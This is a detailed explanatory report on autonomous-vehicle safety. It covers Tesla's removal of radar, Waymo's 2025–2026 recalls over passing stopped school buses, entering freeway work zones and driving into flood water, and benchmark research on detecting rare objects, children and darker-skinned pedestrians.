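Supporters of using cameras alone point to the faults of ordinary radar. Its false echoes can cause needless braking, and Tesla's older automatic emergency braking system could not brake unless radar and camera agreed. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told an Electrek journalist in messages that "vision has become so good that radar actually reduces signal/noise". Supporters also point out that people drive using their eyes.

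The IIHS tests give this position some support. Subaru's system, which uses two forward cameras and no forward radar, did far better than the Honda and Mazda systems, which combine a camera with radar. Two cameras can measure distance by comparing their views, so the software can find an upright object on the road before recognising it as a person. This shows that good camera software can outperform poor use of two kinds of sensor. But IIHS did not include glare or dust in these tests, and Tesla's software works differently from Subaru's.

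Those who favour additional sensors argue that cameras share a weakness that more training cannot remove. If glare or dust hides a pedestrian, eight cameras may miss the person just as one would, while radar still receives an echo. Musk accepted part of this argument, writing that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said that no such radar existed when Tesla decided to remove radar. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) reports that such radars are now widely available and that Tesla engineers had warned against the removal.

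The document in that headline is an internal Tesla paper titled "Radar Saves Us", which the company gave NHTSA during the preliminary evaluation. The agency considers it relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. The paper's contents are not public, but Electrek guesses from the title that it shows radar catching hazards that cameras miss.

An extra sensor can never make an ideal system worse, because the software could ignore it. Real software has to learn when to ignore it, which depends on knowing how well each sensor can detect obstacles in the current conditions. Suppose the chance of an obstacle in the lane is 1 in 1,000, and a radar echo is 500 times as likely if an obstacle is there as if the lane is clear. The echo raises the probability of an obstacle to about 33%. If a camera with a clear view detects nothing, that might reasonably cut the probability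 to 1%, and the car can drive on. If the camera is blinded, detecting nothing is not evidence that the lane is clear, so the probability should stay at 33% and the car should slow down.

Software that fails to detect that a camera is blinded would dismiss a correct radar warning. Adding radar to a Tesla would help most in glare and dust, but only if the car also got better at detecting degraded camera visibility, an ability NHTSA is questioning. Cars with several kinds of sensor also need this ability.

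There are strong physical reasons to add a second type of sensor, but the crash evidence does not yet show how many collisions it would prevent. Teslas with radar have also hit objects, including trailers in clear weather. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly FSD mileage, its detection ranges in fog, smoke and glare, and any tests in reduced visibility from before and after the 2021 change. Mileage broken down by visibility and by the sensors fitted to each car would allow a much better comparison than the nine crashes do.

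## Stopped school buses and closed freeway lanes: Waymo's recalls of 2025 and 2026

In autumn 2025, driverless Waymo cars in Atlanta and Austin repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to pick up or drop off children. In spring 2026, Waymo cars entered freeway lanes that road crews had closed. Waymo recalled its Level 4 software for each fault, but both kinds of incident continued after it updated the cars. No injuries have been reported in either case.

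Glare and dust can hide a pedestrian from a camera, but a school bus or a row of cones is usually in plain view. The hard part is working out what the objects mean together. When a school bus has flashing red lights and an extended stop sign, other drivers must stop, and a row of cones closes a lane that the car's map may show as open.

### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a stopped school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a hinged sign on its side, is extended. In Atlanta in September 2025, a Waymo car with nobody at the wheel drove around such a bus while students were getting off. It passed the stop arm and a second safety device that swings out from the bus, close to the students, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). NHTSA opened an evaluation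 on 17 October because of media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

Most of the known violations come from Austin, where all 519 school district buses carry cameras. A contractor filters the footage, and the district's police decide whether to cite the vehicle's owner. The dates below come from Waymo, the district and the two federal agencies.

| Date | Event |
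|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the software that it later blames, and deploys it widely in mid-September |
| 22 September | A Waymo car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then passes it with the stop arm out |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to issue an urgent fix |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix |
| 20 November | The Austin district, citing 19 violations, demands that Waymo stop driving during school-bus hours |
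| 10 December | Waymo files recall 25E084, covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 11 December to 14 January 2026 | Waymo cars pass at least five more buses in Austin |
| 23 January | The NTSB opens an investigation |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens a recall query, RQ26006 |

### The rule that overrode the stop

Waymo explained the fault in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars stopped or began to stop for a school bus, then moved off while the bus's signals were still active. Waymo designs its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including public and school buses, so when the software classified a waiting car as being in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, it drove the car on.

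This feature had existed earlier without causing the problem. The August release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, and with the new predictions it began to classify waiting cars as blocking priority vehicles. Waymo gives no example, but the software might classify a car waiting in front of a stopped school bus this way if it predicted that the bus was about to pull out instead of staying until the children had crossed.

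The software therefore had two rules for a school bus, to stop for it and to keep out of its way, and it sometimes put the second ahead of the first until Waymo's fix gave stopping priority. A new release had introduced the fault, as one did in the Cruise car that hit an articulated bus. Testing the new predictions alone might not have revealed the fault, because it appeared only when an older feature acted on them.

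Waymo's explanation probably doesn't cover every violation. The company linked 12 citations to the fault, all dated between 25 September and 14 November, but the Austin district alone had counted 19 violations by 20 November. The district's transport director said that some cars had passed without stopping at all, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. Any that occurred before the August release must have had another cause. The November software also included other improvements to the cars' behaviour around school buses, which suggests that Waymo had found more than one weakness.

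### The wrong answer on 12 January 2026

One of the later violations began with a person's mistake. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in daylight and clear weather, an Austin school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. The street has no median, so traffic in both directions had to wait. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

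According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car sent remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered no, and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended.

The NTSB has not explained the assistant's error or described the images the assistant saw. Three cars had driven past the bus in the lane between it and the Waymo car, and they may have blocked part of the view. A flashing lamp can also look dark in a still image. The stop arms should have been a clearer sign if the image showed them in enough detail.

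The question the car sent was a good one, and the car could safely wait for the answer because it was already stopped. But its software allowed it to proceed after a single "no".

An assistant who is nearly always right can still leave considerable doubt. Suppose the car's own software puts the probability that the signals are active at 90%, and assistants answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. After a "no", the probability that the signals are active is

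(0.90 × 0.02) / (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98) = 16%

That is far too high for a car to drive past children. Waymo could require a second person to confirm a "no", or have the car stay stopped while its own cameras detect an extended stop arm. A wrong "yes" from the assistant only makes the car wait longer than necessary, so the software should require much stronger evidence to go than to stay. The NTSB has not published the software's confidence level.

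People drove five of the six vehicles that passed the bus that morning. This gives some support to Waymo's view that its cars should be compared with human drivers, who often break this law. However, the Waymo car had stopped correctly and moved off only because remote staff gave it a wrong answer, so better human driving in Austin would not have prevented the error. The November software fix, as Waymo described it, did not address wrong answers from remote staff.

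### Violations after the remedy

Waymo told the district on 5 November that software updates were in place, but it did not finish installing them until 17 November. The district reported five violations between Waymo's letter and its own letter of 20 November, and some of them may have involved cars without the new software.

The rollout cannot explain the violations in December and January. On 19 December, a Waymo car slowed but did not appear to stop as an adult and a child crossed in front of it, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*. By then the district's cameras had recorded at least 22 violations by Waymo cars, and children were visible in seven of the videos.

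In early December the district had lent Waymo seven buses from different manufacturers and a parking lot, where Waymo tested two cars for four hours. Waymo described the work as collecting data on light patterns and conditions, so it may not have intended the session to prove that the fix worked. The session would have been weak proof anyway. If each car had passed a bus every two minutes, a fault that occurs once in 1,000 encounters would have had only a 21% chance of appearing in the 240 passes. Waymo's cars meet thousands of school buses a week, so a fault that rare could still cause several violations in that time.

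The public figures for Austin do not show whether the fix reduced the rate of violations. The district counted 19 violations in the roughly 13 weeks from the start of classes in August to 20 November, or about 1.5 a week. It counted five more by 12 January, or about one per school week, excluding holidays, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

The district repeatedly asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during school-bus hours, and Waymo refused. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had complied and whether it planned a recall. When it announced the recall, Waymo said it believed the November update had made its cars better than human drivers at handling school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*.

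That claim is difficult to check without knowing how often Waymo's cars and human drivers each met a stopped bus. When Waymo's total reached 24 citations, Austin had issued more than 7,000 to all vehicles, so Waymo accounted for about 0.3% of them. Nobody has published Waymo's share of the traffic that passes the buses. A district police official told FOX 7 Austin for *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* that about 98% of those cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation. Comparing individual drivers with the owner of a whole fleet exaggerates the difference, but the official had a point. A driver who gets a citation can change at once, while every Waymo car keeps making the same mistake until the company finds the cause.

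### NHTSA's recall query

NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as writing that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date. The query does not mean NHTSA has found the fix inadequate, but it could lead the agency to demand a new or wider recall.

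Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing, reports that NHTSA listed eight citations from Austin but marked the total number of incidents as confidential. The total may be much larger than the public record suggests. If NHTSA counted all 19 violations in the district's November letter, and nearly all of them happened before the remedy date, there would have to be roughly 20 or more later incidents for those to be the majority. News reports and official statements identify only about six later incidents in Austin.

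The remedy did not end the problem, but it may have made incidents less frequent, even though most of them happened after it. Waymo's cars ran the faulty release widely for about two months, while almost a year passed between the remedy date and the query. If there were 20 incidents in the first period and 25 in the second, the weekly rate would have fallen by more than three-quarters.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times. If so, later changes may have worked where the November update did not. But incidents can occur without citations. Waymo says the first known case of the original fault, on 22 September 2025, did not result in one. Citations may also be less frequent because many school districts have fewer cameras than Austin and school buses run much less during the summer holidays.

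### Recognising a situation

Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called the Atlanta incident an "edge case", according to Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. Stopped school buses are common, but the particular combination of bus position, signals and traffic that caused the software's error may be rare.

A driving system can detect a bus correctly and still respond wrongly. The software must also recognise that it is a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. It must determine whether a median separates the car from the bus, because many states exempt oncoming traffic on divided roads from stopping. Finally, it must keep the car waiting until the signals end, even if a passing truck hides the bus for a few seconds.

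The software has to combine images over time to detect flashing lights reliably. Suppose a strobe is lit for a tenth of each cycle and the camera takes images at random moments. The lamp has a 90% chance of being dark in a single image, a 35% chance of being dark in all of ten images, and a 4% chance of being dark in all of 30. At ten frames a second, the software would need three seconds of images to establish with fair confidence that the lights were off.

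Combining different clues matters as much. Suppose one freeway lane in 1,000 is closed when a car reaches it, and a cone is 20 times as likely to be beside a closed lane as beside an open one. Detecting a cone raises the probability of a closure to only about 2%, since crews leave cones on open roads too. Also detecting a warning sign and a flashing arrow board raises it to 89% if each is independent and equally strong evidence. Real clues are not fully independent, so the true figure would be lower, but software that assesses each object separately would never reach a confident answer.

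Automated driving systems also have to put temporary rules ahead of permanent ones. In a work zone, cones may close a lane that the painted lines and the stored map both show as open. A police officer's gesture can overrule a green light, and the software has to work out whom the officer is addressing. Austin police have reported that Waymo's cars had trouble with officers' hand signals and with school buses.

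### Thirteen entries into freeway work zones

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides to the public in November 2025 in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. One of its engineering directors said at the time that construction and police activity could be different on freeways and that collisions there would be more severe. Five months later, its cars began driving into work zones.

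NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's recall filing, describes 13 incidents on three days. One car in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign into a planned work zone on 11 April, and five did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars detected and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into an active construction area.

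Waymo stopped its freeway service the next day and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. It says the cars in the Phoenix incidents did not recognise the closure signs. For the Bay Area, it says the software failed to recognise the work zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or did both.

Twelve of the 13 incidents happened on two days, which suggests that several cars encountered the same closures and made the same mistake, as two had with the towed pickup in Phoenix. If the first car to enter a closed lane had triggered a warning to the rest of the fleet, the company might have prevented some of the later entries. Waymo does not say in the filing how far apart the cars were or when its staff learned of the first incident.

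Elliot Slade, a passenger, told CBS News that he and his fiancée rode through a work zone in May. He said there were construction signs and lights, and that the car sped up with police in the distance. It eventually left the highway for a residential area. CBS News does not say whether this was one of the seven incidents on 18 May. Waymo's remedy included a better response to emergency vehicles in work zones, so the company had evidently found a weakness in how its cars responded to them.

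### Why a car might drive between the cones

Cones mark a boundary without forming a solid barrier. If they stand 40 m apart, a typical maximum spacing on a 65 mph road, a car moving at 35 mph can change lanes between two of them without touching either. Software that treats each cone as a small obstacle will find a clear path through the gap. The software has to recognise the row of cones as a line that cars must not cross.

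Recognition and priority can also interact. Planning software commonly gives each possible path a cost, adds up the costs and picks the cheapest path. Let B be the cost of staying in the lane with another hazard ahead, such as a vehicle braking hard. Let p be the estimated probability that the next lane is closed, and H the cost of entering a closed lane. If the next lane has no other cost, the car moves over when

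pH < B

If B is 10 and H is 100, the car will enter the lane whenever it estimates the probability of a closure, p, at below 10%. If the software has detected only one cone and estimates p at 2%, pH is 2, which is less than B, so the car will move over. Engineers can correct this by improving recognition, which raises p, or by raising H. With H at 1,000, pH would be 20 and the car would stay in its lane.

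If H were raised, a single stray cone would keep the software from moving into an open lane, even if that were the only way to avoid a collision. This may be why Waymo changed both recognition and priority. The calculation also shows how a failure to recognise a zone can look like a wrong priority, so the two causes in the filing may not be separate faults.

Waymo also programmed the cars to slow down when they detect that they may be in a work zone, which shortens their stopping distance.

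Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and to let remote staff do more once a car has entered a zone. Remote help is harder to use on a freeway than beside a school bus, because a car at 65 mph travels 290 m while it waits ten seconds for an answer. Information about planned closures can arrive long before the car does, but it will not help if a crew starts early, moves the cones or closes a lane because of an emergency.

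### The return to freeways and California's ban

Waymo began installing the new software on 16 June and had updated every driverless vehicle by 29 June. According to its filing, it began returning to freeways on 25 June, but Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* dates the return to July. The company extended its freeway service to Austin in September.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles running a traffic break on Interstate 280. In a traffic break, officers drive slowly in front of traffic, often weaving across the lanes, to hold it back from a hazard ahead. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that a video showed an officer swerving in front of the car to make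 it slow down.

A traffic break may be even harder to recognise than a work zone, because it can happen on a road with no cones or closure signs. The lanes beside the patrol car are empty, and overtaking a slow vehicle is normally correct. The software has to infer from the patrol car's flashing lights and weaving that the officer is closing every lane. Waymo's June remedy improved the response to emergency vehicles only when the Waymo car detected that it might be in a work zone, so it may not have applied on Interstate 280.

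On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways, a targeted restriction of the kind its 2026 regulations allow, and it announced the ban on 17 November. The department called Waymo's freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering zones where people were working, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The DMV said the November incidents came after Waymo's corrective measures and despite an earlier restriction, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

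The ban has no end date. Before it can be lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The company also suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets but kept testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* counts this as Waymo's second freeway pause since the 2025 launch. Including the restrictions that followed the Phoenix incidents in April, Waymo has limited freeway driving because of work zones at least three times.

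Waymo replied that the incidents on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions, and that its cars were still making more than half a million trips a week on surface streets. It also claims 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. These figures are relevant to whether robotaxis should operate at all, but they are weak evidence of how the cars handle freeway work zones, which make up only a small part of the distance they have driven.

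The absence of collisions is weak evidence too. The recall filing and the DMV's statement describe 16 entries into work zones. Even if none ended in a collision and each was an independent trial, that record would be consistent with a collision rate of up to about one in six entries. The DMV therefore had good reason to act before anyone was hurt, particularly because Waymo had already had one chance to fix the fault. The ban also applied only to freeways, which left most of the company's service running.

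### The flooded road

Recall 26E026 concerns an incident on 20 April 2026, in which an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Better water detection alone would not have prevented this, because the car had already detected the hazard but responded too weakly.

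Slowing down is a reasonable response to a puddle, but water 50 cm deep looks much the same on the surface as water 5 cm deep. Software can estimate the depth from a map of the road's shape. If the road dips 50 cm below the water's edge, the water is probably about that deep. When the depth is unknown, a car that slows down and continues risks driving into deep water, whereas a car that stops can wait or turn round.

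Waymo's interim remedy used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood, but it did not change how the cars respond to water. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and the final remedy was still in development when Waymo filed the recall in May. CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas that month because its cars were entering flooded streets. The interim limits therefore seem to have been too narrow, or the forecasts behind them too unreliable.

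### What remains undisclosed

Waymo left the federal recall form's field for the cause of the defect blank in all three filings. In describing the school-bus fault, it still explains which rule overrode the stop and which software change triggered the problem. In describing the freeway fault, however, Waymo does not identify the "other freeway hazards" that its software tried to avoid or give any speeds or distances. It also does not say whether the software had detected the cones, whether passengers were aboard or whether workers were nearby.

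The count of freeway incidents may also be incomplete. Waymo wrote that it stopped freeway driving after considering the seven Bay Area incidents, the earlier ones in Phoenix "and other events", which it did not describe. The recall covers software dating back to March 2022, so the weakness probably existed before the public freeway service began. The school-bus fault, by contrast, came from one identifiable release.

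Logs from the November incidents near Burlingame could show whether the remedy failed or the cars met a different problem. If the software classified the lane as closed and the car entered anyway, the priority rule would still be at fault. If it classified the lane as open, Waymo would need to improve recognition, and the logs should show which signs or cones the software missed or failed to connect. NHTSA asks a similar question about the school buses in its query, and the NTSB is investigating those incidents separately.

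## What tests on rare objects and scenes show

Cruise and Waymo both called failures of their cars edge cases or exceptionally rare. Such a claim is hard to check without a definition that researchers can measure. Schmidt and colleagues define a corner case by the data used to train the software. If x is what the sensors record, y is the correct label and P is the distribution of the training data, a new observation is a corner case when

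P(x, y) ≈ 0

In a semantic corner case, the scene as a whole looks familiar but contains something new, such as an aeroplane on a city street or an unfamiliar version of a known object. The underside of the overturned truck near Naples may have been an example. In a covariate corner case, the objects are familiar but the whole image looks different, as when fog or dust covers a street the software would recognise in clear weather.

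By this definition, a scene that is ordinary to people can be a corner case for a particular system, and vice versa. One earlier scheme lists a traffic jam as an anomaly, but BMW and Daimler have Level 3 systems that work only in traffic jams. Level 3 systems drive themselves but can ask the driver to take over.

The formula sets no cut-off for "approximately zero", and no two camera images are identical, so software has to estimate how similar a new image is to the training images. By definition, a corner case stops being one once examples of it are added to the training data, but a detector may still miss the object, as the scores for trailers show.

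### Precision, recall and average precision

*Camera and LiDAR BEV Fusion for Cooperative 3D Object Detection* (2026) reports a test that combined roadside sensors with a car's own view. The detector found 147 of 164 trucks, so its recall, the share of real objects it finds, was 89.6%. One of its 148 truck detections was a false alarm, so its precision, the share of detections that are real, was 99.3%.

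Both figures depend on the confidence threshold. Average precision summarises performance across all thresholds. Suppose a scene contains four trucks and a detector produces five boxes, listed here from most to least confident.

| Confidence | Real truck? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Yes | 100% | 25% |
| 0.90 | Yes | 100% | 50% |
| 0.70 | No | 67% | 50% |
| 0.60 | Yes | 75% | 75% |
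| 0.40 | No | 60% | 75% |

In its simplest form, average precision is the mean of the precision values at each newly found truck, with zero for the missed truck. Here that is (100 + 100 + 75 + 0) / 4, or 69%. Mean average precision, or mAP, is the mean of this score over all classes.

On nuScenes, a public driving dataset, a box counts as correct if it has the right class and its centre lies within a set distance of the true centre. The official score is an average over distance limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m, according to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026).

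This rule can lower the score a lot even when the detector misses no trucks. If the second box in the example is 3 m off-centre, the detector still registers the same three trucks, but that box counts as a false alarm at the three stricter limits. Average precision at those limits falls to 37.5%, and the overall score drops from 69% to 45%.

### Scores by class

*DGFusion* (2025) describes a detector that combines lidar and cameras, and reports its scores on the nuScenes validation and test sets. The shares of labelled objects come from *Real-Aug* (2023), except the trailer share, which comes from *Li-ViP3D++* (2026).

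| Class | Share of labelled objects | Validation score | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 42.4% | 89.3 | 88.8 |
| Pedestrian | One of the two commonest classes | 89.0 | 90.1 |
| Bus | 1.6% | 76.4 | 71.0 |
| Truck | 8.3% | 65.5 | 60.7 |
| Trailer | About 2% | 43.2 | 64.5 |
| Construction vehicle | 1.4% | 30.7 | 40.1 |

Newer models have higher average scores. Narayanan, Sai and colleagues (2026), in *MambaFusion*, report an mAP of 74.9 on the validation set, compared with 69.2 for *DGFusion*. They say they got their test-set result without test-time augmentation, which raises scores by combining predictions from altered copies of the input. But they also say they apply it when they describe their method, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

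The trailer score differs by 21 points between two sets of 150 scenes. A likely reason is that trailers cluster in a few places. *CRAFT* (2022) notes that trailers in nuScenes are often parked near buildings and partly hidden, so scenes from a few freight yards could largely determine the score. A ranking of classes based on one set of scenes is therefore less reliable than it appears.

*Li-ViP3D++* attributes its weak trailer score to scarce examples, but buses are a strong counterexample. They are about as rare as trailers and construction vehicles, yet score far higher in *DGFusion* and *Li-ViP3D++*. They also score higher than trucks, which are five times as common.

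Shape and position explain much of the difference. Construction vehicles vary more in appearance than buses and often stand behind barriers, while buses usually drive on the open road. According to *CRAFT*, a trailer returns an average of 38 radar points, compared with 89 for a bus of similar size. *Real-Aug* reports that lidar points are also sparser on construction vehicles than on buses, which makes construction vehicles harder to separate from the background.

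According to *AdaptiveShape* (2023), trailers of very different lengths can look the same from behind. If a detector assumes a length of 8 m for a 14 m trailer, the centre of its box will be 3 m out even if the rear face is in exactly the right place. The box then fails three of the four distance limits, although a car approaching from behind needs only the position of the rear face. *AdaptiveShape* suggests scoring the position of the front or rear face instead.

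The class rule can also make a detector look worse than it is. If the detector calls a trailer a truck, the test counts both a miss and a false alarm, although either label would usually be good enough for braking. The label mattered a great deal in the Tempe crash, however, because Uber's software used it to predict the pedestrian's path.

*DGFusion* tested the effect of training set size more directly by training versions of its model on 10%, 25% and all of the data. The table shows their validation scores.

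| Class | 10% of the data | 25% | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 86.4 | 86.6 | 89.3 |
| Truck | 61.1 | 61.9 | 65.5 |
| Trailer | 42.9 | 43.2 | 43.2 |
| Construction vehicle | 23.3 | 25.4 | 30.7 |

Ten times as much data barely changed the trailer score but raised the construction-vehicle score by more than 7 points. This fits the earlier finding by Kumar and colleagues that more examples alone would not solve the problem of detecting large objects.

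This evidence isn't conclusive. The lidar half of the model started from a pre-trained network, which may already have learned from the full dataset. Another model in the same comparison, GraphAlign++, improved from 26.8 to 56.7 on trailers when its training data rose from 10% to 25%. Scarcity probably matters most when a model has seen very few trailers, and geometry matters more after that.

### Children and darker-skinned pedestrians

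Detectors score about as well on pedestrians as on cars, but a high average can hide worse results for some people. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, found that standard detectors did about five percentage points worse on darker-skinned pedestrians than on lighter-skinned ones in a US driving dataset. The gap remained when the researchers left out partly hidden pedestrians.

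Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test with eight pedestrian detectors. They added 20,115 age labels, 16,070 gender labels and 3,513 skin-tone labels to 8,311 images. The first version of their paper, *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, reported that detection was 19.67 percentage points worse for children than for adults and 7.52 points worse for darker-skinned people than for lighter-skinned people.

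The researchers later revised the paper and renamed it *Bias Behind the Wheel*. The revised abstract reports a gap of 20.14 points for children, but its main findings now include a gender gap at night instead of a skin tone gap. News coverage of the paper under its original title therefore gives skin tone more emphasis than the revised version does.

The skin-tone sample was much smaller than the age sample, but it was large enough that a 7.5-point gap could be meaningful. If a fifth of the 3,513 labels belonged to darker-skinned people and detectors missed 30% of everyone, chance would produce a gap larger than about 4 points only one time in 20. This calculation assumes that all labels are independent, but labels from the same video are not. Lighting, distance and clothing may also differ between the groups.

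The gap for children is larger and more consistent across the two versions. Height probably explains part of it, since a 1.2 m child at 40 m looks as tall in the image as a 1.75 m adult at 58 m. This suggests that higher resolution could help, in addition to more training images of children. All these tests used research detectors on camera images, so they do not show whether a production car or a robotaxi with lidar has the same gaps.

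### Objects outside the usual classes

nuScenes scores ten classes, and a detector trained only on those has no label for a dog or a fallen sofa. In *CODA* (2022), Li, Chen and colleagues assembled 1,500 real driving scenes containing an average of four unusual objects each, from more than 30 categories. Standard detectors trained on large driving datasets achieved an average recall of no more than 12.8% on them. A detector designed to find unknown objects also failed to find them reliably.

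*CODA* is now mainly of historical interest, because detectors have improved and many newer models learn from images paired with text. It tested detectors on camera images only, so an object they missed might still have produced a solid cluster of lidar points. It also tested only detection, and a car that detects a sofa still has to decide whether to brake or go round it.

Waymo's long-tail dataset, *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), tests that decision with 4,021 short segments selected from the company's driving logs. The segments include animals, debris, people directing traffic and vehicles cutting across the car's path. The system must use camera images, the car's recent movement and a simple route instruction to choose a path for the next five seconds.

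To estimate how rare such scenes are, the researchers searched 6.39 million miles of driving. They used automatic rules to pick out 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or roughly 0.03% of the total. At that rate, a car driven 12,000 miles a year would cover about four such miles annually.

Most of the selection rules rely on labels from Waymo's own software, so an object that the software never detected could not trigger them. Waymo partly compensated by using Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, to search for scenes containing unusual objects.

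Human raters graded three possible paths in each scene from 0 to 10, deducting points for danger, illegality, slow reactions, needless braking and inefficiency. A model's path receives the grade of a rated path if it stays close enough to it. Beyond that limit the grade falls according to

score = s × 0.1^(r − 1)

where s is the grade of the rated path and r is the model's distance from it divided by the permitted distance. At speeds of 11 m/s (25 mph) or more, the permitted sideways distance is 1 m after three seconds. A path 1.5 m to the side of one graded 10 would therefore score 3.2 at that moment. If it were back within the limit at five seconds, the average would be 6.6. No path receives less than 4 overall.

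This scoring method is fairer than measuring the distance from the recorded driver's path, since there may be several good ways round an obstacle. But the minimum score of 4 limits how well the scale separates the worst paths, where the differences matter most, so a path that would kill somebody and a harmless wrong turn can both score 4.

The best published result in 2025 was an average of 7.99, and raters treated 6 as the minimum for a safe and feasible path. An average that high can still include many scenes below the minimum. For example, a model that scored 9 in four-fifths of the scenes and 4 in the rest would average 8.

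### Work zones with perfect perception

It is unclear from Waymo's freeway recall whether its cars failed to recognise the work zones or gave them too little priority. Work-zone tests can assess recognition and prioritisation separately. For *Dash2Sim*, Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026) converted dashcam videos from 17 US cities into 4,244 simulated work-zone scenes and used 2,201 of them to test planning software.

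The simulator gave the software the exact position of every vehicle, cone and barrier, so poor perception could not cause failures. The scores in the table are out of 100 and combine safety, progress, comfort and staying in the permitted area. The last column gives the scores after the researchers removed all moving traffic.

| Planner | Score | Collision rate | Score without moving traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
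| PlanTF (learned) | 17.7 | 4.3% | 18.3 |
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 24.0 | 51.8% | 32.2 |
| Pluto (learned) | 32.7 | 10.5% | 31.0 |
| PDM-Closed (rule-based) | 53.0 | 2.2% | 56.4 |
| Pluto with added safety rules | 57.5 | 4.7% | 62.2 |

Removing the traffic made little difference for most planners, so the work zone's layout seems to be the main difficulty. PlanTF had few collisions largely because it barely moved. The rule-based planner was also safe but struggled to change lanes.

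Ghosh and colleagues treated only the lanes along the human driver's route as open. When they allowed any lane on the map, the best planner's score rose from 57.5 to 68.8, and the share of runs in which it left the permitted area fell from 17.8% to 1.2%. So it often drove in mapped lanes that cones had closed. Waymo's cars made a similar error on the freeway, though their software is very different from these research planners.

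The planners had learned from ordinary driving, and training on work zones helped. When Ghosh and colleagues trained PlanTF on work-zone scenes from one city, its score improved across all 17 cities, and adding scenes from more cities raised it further.

The test has weaknesses that could raise or lower its scores. Its maps are sometimes wrong, it omits traffic lights, and the simulated drivers do not negotiate or obey flaggers as people would. The researchers also kept only scenes in which replaying the human driver's route scored above 90. This removed faulty reconstructions, but probably also some real work zones where the driver had to brake hard or cross into an oncoming lane.

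### Thirty-six production cars on a Chinese highway

Simulated planners and research detectors differ from the systems people can buy. In July 2025 the Chinese car platform Dongchedi, working with the state broadcaster CCTV, put 36 production cars with Level 2 systems through staged hazards. The six scenarios on a closed stretch of highway included roadworks with a truck, a crashed vehicle at night and an animal crossing the road.

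No car passed all six highway scenarios. Tesla's Model 3 and Model X did best, passing five each, while many other cars passed half or fewer. The test showed the public that systems sold as capable highway assistants could drive into large, visible obstacles.

Critics objected that the staged vehicles did not move exactly the same way for every car. A slightly shorter gap or later swerve can make an avoidable crash unavoidable. With so few runs, chance can also affect the results. If all 36 cars were equally good and had a 50% chance of passing each of six scenarios, with one attempt at each, then by luck alone about four would pass five or six, and about four would pass one or none.

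The ranking of individual cars is therefore weak evidence. Tesla's result is somewhat stronger because two of its models did equally well, which would happen by chance only about 1% of the time for any two cars chosen in advance. The broad finding is stronger still because it is based on the whole group of cars.

Testers also learn little about the cause from a pass or a crash. A car may hit a truck because its camera missed it, because its software predicted that the truck would move, or because it braked too late. Dongchedi could show that a system failed, but the manufacturer would need the car's internal data to find out which step to fix.

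### Five hundred synthetic tree trucks

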